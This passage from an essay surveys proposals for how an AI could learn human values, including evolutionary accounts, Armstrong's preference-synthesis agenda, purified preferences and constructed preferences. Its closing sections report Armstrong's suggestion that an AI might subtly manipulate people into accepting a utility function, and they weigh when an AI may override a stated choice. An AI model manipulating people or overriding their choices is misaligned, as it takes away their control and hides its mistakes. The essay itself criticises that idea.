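The most ambitious proposal uses evolutionary psychology to define human values as the preferences about outcomes that people have because of how they evolved. These include wants that serve a person and their family, as well as the sense of fairness and other compromises that allow groups to cooperate. Supporters argue that, even if the science is incomplete, it gives an AI a definite subject to investigate and a theory of when wants are mistaken. An evolved want is suspect when the environment has changed too much for it to serve its original function, as with a taste for sugar in a city full of doughnut shops.

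An AI can use the theory of error to identify the mismatch, but not to decide what to do about it. It could respect the craving, suppress it or change the food on sale. Supporters acknowledge that choosing among these options takes a further judgement, and some would ask what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

A more modest use of evolution is to inform the AI's starting assumptions about planners, which behaviour alone can't supply. Robson and Robalino's argument counts against a planner that ignores all rewards and follows a fixed list of actions, because no list could cover places and problems that a person's ancestors never met. But it doesn't count against a person who pursues whatever they value least, because that person behaves exactly like an ordinary person in every environment, and selection acts only on behaviour. The AI could rule out such a person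 by defining a signal as positive if it strengthens the behaviour that led to it. This convention is sensible, but it would count every craving as a value.

Evolution is more helpful for comparing ordinary explanations. Before seeing any lunches, an AI should think the lunch-goer is more likely to have a weakness for nearby sugar than for shops with blue signs. But evolutionary explanations are easier to invent than to test. Impatience could come from uncertainty about danger, from a fixed discount curve or from the way felt value adapts. All three explanations predict impatience, but they have different implications for whether the AI should correct it.

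A third proposal is to treat feelings of reward as evidence about a person's values, without assuming that the feelings are the values. Suppose the lunch-goer is disgusted by a blue cheese at the café. They may have a real objection to eating it, or an inborn aversion to mould. Say the AI gives these probabilities of 30% and 20%, treats them as independent and assumes that either would be enough to cause disgust. Once it has seen the disgust, the probability of a real objection rises to

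0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 68%

If it then learns that the lunch-goer has the inborn aversion, the probability falls back to 30%, because the aversion already explains the disgust. People seem to reason this way when they decide a reaction is "just" squeamishness and try the cheese.

Critics object that nothing in the feelings shows which are evidence of values and which are interference. Avoiding mould could just as well be one of the lunch-goer's values. Defenders reply that a hidden quantity can be useful even if no amount of data would determine it precisely. Physicists use temperature to predict how a gas will behave, though the motion of its particles never fixes the temperature exactly. That is a reasonable defence of the idea as a way to predict people, but it is less help to an AI that has to order lunch, because the AI would choose different food depending on how it sorted the feelings.

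### Objections to grounding values in evolution

People do not simply pursue reproductive fitness. They use contraception, adopt children and join celibate religious orders. This would be a decisive objection to an AI that tried to maximise everyone's descendants, but nobody in this debate recommends that, and the optimal-reward framework predicts that people will care about things other than fitness. If the AI should instead serve people's actual motives, it needs to study those people, and can use their evolutionary history only as a source of hypotheses about what it will find.

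A second objection is that the origin of a motive doesn't justify it. Selection may have favoured revenge and hostility to strangers as well as kindness. Supporters can answer that they are only describing what people value, without claiming that it is good. But an AI that acts on the description is assuming that those motives are worth satisfying, which is a normative assumption. The origin of a motive doesn't discredit it either. Parents' love for their children has an evolutionary explanation too, and that is no reason for an AI to dismiss it as a bias.

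Selection shaped the motives that most people share, but one person may be far more curious, cautious or sociable than another. An AI can allow for this by starting from the typical person and updating as it learns about the individual. This should work well for traits that vary moderately, but it will work badly for people with very unusual values, because the AI will need a lot of evidence before it stops interpreting those values as mistakes.

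Finally, people learn many of their values from their families, their friends and the language they speak. Some researchers argue that inborn rewards explain little of what people want once they are fed and safe, and that most of what they then care about consists of ideas absorbed from their culture, with only loose links to any basic drive. An evolutionary account can accommodate some of this. In Singh and colleagues' framework, inborn rewards capture what is useful across many environments and leave the rest to learning, so we should expect people raised in different places to want different things. But an AI that knows people learn values still doesn't know which ones a particular person has learned. If the lunch-goer prefers the vegetarian café because they think it is wrong to eat animals, an AI could not have predicted that from ancestral drives for food or safety. An AI that gave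 extra weight to ancient motives would tend to conclude that the person really wants the doughnuts and doesn't sincerely hold the principle.

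## From actual motives to an idealised person

The lunch-goer may crave doughnuts, enjoy café lunches more and hold a principle that favours the café. An AI that had learned all this would still have to decide which lunch is good for them. It could combine the person's actual motives, or infer what an idealised agent would want, meaning a version of the person with their errors removed.

### A person made of several agents

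Armstrong has sketched a formal model of a person whose motives conflict. It has five parts:

- Several sub-agents, each with its own reward function and its own biases.
- Rules for partial belief updates. One function picks which beliefs a new observation changes at all, and another sets how far they move.
- A limited set of conceivable actions, which all the sub-agents share. Anything outside it simply doesn't occur to the person.
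- A weighing function, which gives each sub-agent's verdict a weight that depends on the situation and then outputs an action.
- Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or ways of deciding, such as wanting not to crave cigarettes. An introspection function runs occasionally and moves some feature of the person closer to them.

Suppose the lunch-goer has two sub-agents, one for appetite and one for long-term plans. Appetite has a weight of 0.2 at home and 0.8 at the door of the doughnut shop, and plans have the rest. (The numbers are only for illustration, since Armstrong gives no formula for the weights.)

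| | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for appetite | 6 | 3 |
| Reward for long-term plans | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted total at home | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Weighted total at the door | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The person sets out for the café but stops for doughnuts. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the same reversal, but here it comes from a change in which motive dominates.

Now add a false belief. The person thinks there is only a 10% chance of a free table, and will go hungry if there isn't one. A friend then says there are tables, which is nine times as likely to happen if it is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the chance should rise to 50%. In Armstrong's model, the new odds are

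new odds = u(strength of the evidence) × old odds

If u takes the square root, the odds only triple, and the chance rises to 25%. At home, the person then values the café at 0.25 × 8.6 = 2.2, less than the 2.8 for doughnuts, so they don't set out. With a full update, the value would have been 4.3. Ringing the café to reserve a table would solve the problem, but if that isn't among the conceivable actions, the AI can't conclude that the person dislikes reserving tables.

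Finally, suppose the person has a meta-preference for keeping to their plans. One evening they think about the week's lunches, and this introspection lowers appetite's weight at the door from 0.8 to 0.7. The café now scores higher there, 5.1 to 4.8.

Armstrong doesn't say how the weighing function works, when introspection happens or how much it can change, and he calls his account of meta-preferences deliberately vague. An observer can't tell from a person's choices whether they have a strong appetite with a small weight or a weaker one with a larger weight, because only the product of weight and reward affects what they do. Above all, the model explains how several motives produce one action, but not which of them the AI should serve.

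### Building one utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong took up that question in a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring. People supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

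The agenda starts from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that the person imagines as differing in only one respect, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong locates these preferences in people's mental models rather than in their behaviour, so the impossibility theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. He acknowledges that treating those mental models as the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

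People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI also has to consider what they would think if someone asked. Questions can create preferences that weren't there before, especially long questions that lead the person along. Armstrong therefore allows only short hypothetical questions that leave the person in roughly their normal state of mind. The AI then combines the answers:

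- It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person hasn't considered.
- It puts them on a common scale, with a weight for how strongly the person holds each one. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
- It raises or lowers those weights according to the person's meta-preferences.
- It adds everything up into one utility function.

Suppose the lunch-goer has one reason to choose doughnuts, taste, with a weight of 3, and two reasons to choose the café, health and principle, with a weight of 2 each. The café wins 4 to 3. If they wish cravings influenced them less, and this halves the weight of taste, the café wins 4 to 1.5. If they instead wish they worried less about their health, and this halves the weight of health, the two options tie at 3. The same wants can therefore support different lunches, depending on how the person would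 like to change.

Idealising a person removes most of the influence of their false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI records a preference for happiness and respect. But bad values remain, and Armstrong says that the utility function of a selfish or bigoted person will be selfish or bigoted unless their own meta-preferences oppose this.

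Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. "Simple preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight. Armstrong puts meta-preferences in an order and lets each adjust only those below it, which avoids most such loops but leaves the self-referring ones unsolved. He also suggests combining preferences about one's own identity with a rule close to taking the lowest score instead of the sum, so that a large gain elsewhere couldn't easily make up for losing something central to who the person is.

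In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and concluded that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Extending preferences to new situations looks harder than combining them. One commenter valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have it, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work it out for him. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, but he considers this a problem of giving mental symbols a meaning rather than of combining preferences.

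Another commenter said that once someone has chosen a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check its output against. Armstrong accepted this and said he was constructing a utility function rather than discovering one. He gave the whole approach a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

### What the person would want without errors

The other approach starts from an ideal. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, say that a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

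This works well when everyone agrees on the goal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, which can reasonably be called a mistake. Complete information would likewise correct the lunch-goer's false belief about tables. Complete self-control would let them walk past the doughnut shop if they wanted to, but it wouldn't determine whether they should want to.

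More information may also fail to correct some distorted wants. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone who has never been able to afford the café may have stopped wanting to eat there, and telling them the price wouldn't bring back the want, because they already know it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, goes further by allowing the imagined person to grow as well as to avoid mistakes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. In Christiano's version, simulated people deliberate in an ideal environment until they reach an answer.

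Armstrong objects that such deliberation could go wrong through social pressure, or through small changes that leave the participants with values their earlier selves would reject. He argues that its output can't be what we mean by human values, because we can already describe ways for it to fail. Defenders reply that the simulated people could think of the same dangers and guard against them. He answers that they might not notice the dangers until they had already altered themselves. Both sides have a point, because wiser successors would be better at solving technical problems, but we have more reason to trust our present values than theirs.

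### Discarding choices made in suspect conditions

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to stay closer to what people actually choose. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel's method separates the objects on offer from the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the layout of a shop. The method ranks A as better for the person than B if they pick A over B in all conditions, and gives no ranking if the choice changes with the conditions.

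The lunch-goer orders the café lunch the night before but buys doughnuts at the door, so the method can't yet rank the two lunches. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel delete suspect choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they had decided. The method doesn't determine whether the smell of doughnuts is an impairment or useful information about how good the doughnuts will be. If it is an impairment, only the café orders remain and the café lunch ranks higher. If it is useful information, the AI should keep the choices at the door.

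Such influences can also affect choices made in advance. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. So an AI that relied on the lunch-goer's advance orders would need to know when they had last eaten before ordering.

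Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a more mathematical correction in 2001, for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to choices the patient made in an earlier survey, then removes loss aversion and distorted probabilities from the fitted model. For the towers of cups, with points counted from zero, using the true probability of 20% lowers the unstable tower's value from 15.7 to 12.0. The stable tower's value is 14.0, so the correction reverses the preference.

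Infante and colleagues question whether people in such experiments make an error in reasoning. The participants know the odds because the researchers have told them, so they may not have reasoned from a false belief even if they act as if they held one. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well without describing how people reach them, so a choice that departs from it need not result from a mistake in reasoning.

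### Measuring experience instead

Instead of purifying a person's preferences, an AI could judge what is good for them by how their life feels. On this view, the better lunch is the one with the higher total of good feeling, added up minute by minute. Ten minutes of eating doughnuts at 8 out of 10 and fifty sluggish minutes at 4 give 280. Forty minutes in the café at 6 and twenty at 5 give 340, so the café lunch is better, even though no minute of it feels as good as eating the doughnuts.

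This standard can conflict with every preference the person has, including their considered ones. If the lunch-goer chooses the café on principle but would enjoy doughnuts more, the standard favours doughnuts. Total enjoyment is also difficult to measure, because most of the data come from people's judgements of their own happiness, and those depend on context too. When people judge their lives as a whole, they give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Their scores also shift as pleasure adapts to expectations.

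### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues think that the attempts to purify preferences tacitly assume that each person has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and a faulty psychological shell that interferes with its decisions. On this view, removing the errors reveals what the inner agent wanted. They argue that psychologists have found no such agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and nobody has identified a mental process that produces a complete set of preferences once the biases are gone.

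Slow, reflective thinking evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, and much of its work may be to help when automatic thinking gets into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect a later addition like this to have complete preferences of its own, which weakens the case for treating reflective thinking as the inner agent and automatic thinking as the shell.

In their test case, a cafeteria customer called Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter, and would even pay slightly more for it. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit his true preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he made no errors. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the display would affect him.

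SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give. If this doesn't settle which is better overall, he has no preference between them. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he makes no mistake in reasoning if he takes it, so his choice depends on the display just as Joe's does. If we insisted that a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up. The manager couldn't predict which one, and it would be odd to say that Joe already had it.

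An AI that removed Joe's attention bias would therefore find no underlying preference about where to put the cake. Many other inconsistencies raise the same problem. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

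### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. We can infer from her other attitudes, without any theory of a second self, that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accepted in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising, but argued that his example still makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

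Hausman seems to be right about her, because her concern, knowledge and regret all favour the same choice. The lunch-goer whose plans, regrets and judgements favour the café is probably in a similar position. Joe isn't, because he has no plan or regret that favours either food.

Some defenders go further and define purified preferences by consistency alone, as the preferences a person would have if all their attitudes fitted together, whatever mental process produced them. This avoids any claim about psychology, but a set of attitudes can usually be made consistent in more than one way. Joe would be just as consistent if he always chose cake as if he always chose fruit. An AI would need other evidence to pick between these, and sometimes there won't be any.

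Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the same techniques. A doctor with an unconscious patient has to act, and may reasonably adjust inconsistent survey answers to fit a model she can use, but she shouldn't claim that the result was hidden in the patient's mind. Sugden has also proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without referring to preferences. By that standard, an AI would serve Joe well by making both foods easy to get.

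Hausman adds that satisfying a preference, even one free of error, isn't what makes a life go well. People's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are well informed and choosing for their own sake, unlike someone who eats lunch at the café to help a friend.

### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers are wrong to start from preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct these rankings from reasons, using concepts such as healthy, honest or kind, which both describe and evaluate. An AI that knows only the ranking can't tell how to extend it to new cases. Suppose two people prefer the same café, one because it is quiet and the other because it serves no meat. If the café adds a beef stew to its menu, the first may not care, while the second may stop going.

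Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that values sometimes have no common scale. They describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If one option improves slightly, someone who rated the two exactly equal would now choose it, but someone who couldn't compare them may still be unable to. A single number for each option can't represent this, but a range can. If one option is worth between 4 and 10 and another between 6 and 8, the ranges overlap and the AI should record no ranking. Such gaps in people's rankings seem to be common. Li cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

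Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of their values separately, tries to weigh those values against each other, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked, as it does for Joe. He judges cake better for pleasure and fruit better for health, fails to weigh the two, and takes whatever is in front of him. An AI that modelled these stages wouldn't have to invent a bias to explain his choice.

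Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could infer people's values despite their mistakes by assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. The AI would then give more weight to decisions that followed longer thought. This assumption rules out the interpretation that a person is deliberately aiming for the worst outcome, which a preference for simple explanations can't do. But it is still a normative assumption, and it can mislead the AI because some people think longest when they are looking for an excuse.

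Their larger proposal is that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of targeting preferences. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. Li extends this to hospitals, where nurses and doctors share some ethical principles but emphasise different parts of care, so averaging their preferences could lose what matters to each. Role standards can rule out some behaviour, such as lying about the café's tables, without any theory of an ideal self. But a good assistant also tries to help, so it still needs some idea of what would benefit this particular person. Li also warns that agreed standards favour groups with the time and institutions to take part in the negotiation.

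### Preferences that the AI helps to make

So far we have assumed that the person's motives exist before the AI tries to learn them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form preferences as they choose, answer questions and use technology. After choosing, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their earlier preference was weak. They also give different answers depending on whether someone asks them to choose, rate or price the same options.

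This makes it harder to infer what a person prefers from what they choose. Suppose the lunch-goer has no firm view about soup, and the AI recommends it on Monday. They accept, come to like soup a little more because they chose it, and accept it more readily on Tuesday. By Friday the AI has five observations in favour of soup, but the later ones partly reflect its first recommendation. If it had recommended salad, it might now have equally good evidence for salad. Comparing people who received different first recommendations would show how large the effect is, but not what a person would have preferred without a recommendation, and they may not have had a preference at all.

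Kanwal and Tran therefore put the person's preferences inside the system that the AI acts on:

next (world, preferences, beliefs) depends on the present (world, preferences, beliefs), the AI's action and the design of the interaction

The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, from passing wants up to lasting values. If D is the amount of conflict at each step, and later steps count for less by a factor γ, then

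sum over steps t of γ^t × D(t) must not exceed a set tolerance

Another requires that the person, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened.

An AI could meet both limits by making the lunch-goer so fond of doughnuts that the conflict and the regret disappear. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which should forbid this, but the framework then depends mostly on those limits. Their framework is an untested sketch, and choosing the tolerances would take a further value judgement.

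They build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who showed that when a person's preferences change, familiar methods already favour those from one time over those from another. Learning from demonstrations favours the person's earlier preferences, while RLHF favours those they have after interacting with the AI. One cautious alternative is to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, but often few other policies do.

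Armstrong's model of irrationality includes a different safeguard. He calls an AI's beliefs about a person historical if the probabilities it gives to their possible reward functions don't depend on its own actions. Such an AI treats the reward function as a fact to discover, and gains nothing by changing it to something easier to satisfy. His later agenda similarly targets a person's preferences around a particular time. The drawback is that this target goes out of date, whereas a good assistant should eventually notice if the lunch-goer really does grow to love soup.

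### When may an AI act against a stated choice?

An AI that lists lunches can't avoid some influence, because it has to put one at the top, and for someone like Joe that may decide the matter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that whoever arranges the options should do so in the way that does the most good. That is fair when no arrangement is neutral, but it doesn't justify ignoring a choice the person has already made. An AI could put the café first because the lunch-goer said last night that they wanted to go there, tell them why it is first, and still order doughnuts if they ask.

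Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish such influence from rational persuasion. Giving someone reasons leaves them in control of their decision, whereas using a flaw in their thinking to steer them reduces that control, even if they end up better off. Infante and colleagues reply that this again assumes an inner agent whom persuasion reaches and nudges bypass. The distinction still seems useful without that assumption, because people can inspect and reject a reason but may never notice the order of a menu.

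Armstrong met this problem in his own agenda. He expects that if an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", most people would reject the answer simply because a machine had imposed it. He suggested involving them in constructing the utility function, and added that if it were clearly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting the function. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter's suggestion is better, because a refusal might be stubbornness but might also be the only sign that the AI has made a mistake.

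That possibility matters because an AI's confidence in an override depends on the planner it assumes. Suppose it is 80% sure that the café is better for the lunch-goer by 2 units, and otherwise thinks the doughnuts are better by 2. Switching the order gains the person 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units on average. If the loss of control and trust from being overruled is worse than 1.2 units, the AI should leave the order alone. The 80% may also come entirely from assuming that the person is impatient, so the real chance of being wrong could be much higher than 20%. Asking "you said you wanted the café today, do you still?" takes almost no effort and avoids most of the risk.

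The case for intervening is stronger when the person is wrong about a plain fact, the harm is serious and there is no time to ask. If the lunch-goer orders a dish without knowing it contains something they are dangerously allergic to, the AI should hold the order until they reply. This goes against their instruction but not anything they want. An unconscious patient has no present choice to override, so it is reasonable to act on the best available reconstruction of what they would choose.

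People can also ask an AI to resist their later requests. On Sunday the lunch-goer might tell it to order from the café all week and ignore any request for doughnuts, then ask for doughnuts on Wednesday. Either choice goes against something they said. Their meta-preference supports Sunday's instruction, but they may have learned something new by Wednesday, or Sunday's plan may have come from guilt after a large meal. The AI could reduce the conflict by asking on Sunday how they want to be able to cancel the instruction. If they choose a twenty-minute wait, it can hold Wednesday's request for twenty minutes and then order the doughnuts if they still want them.
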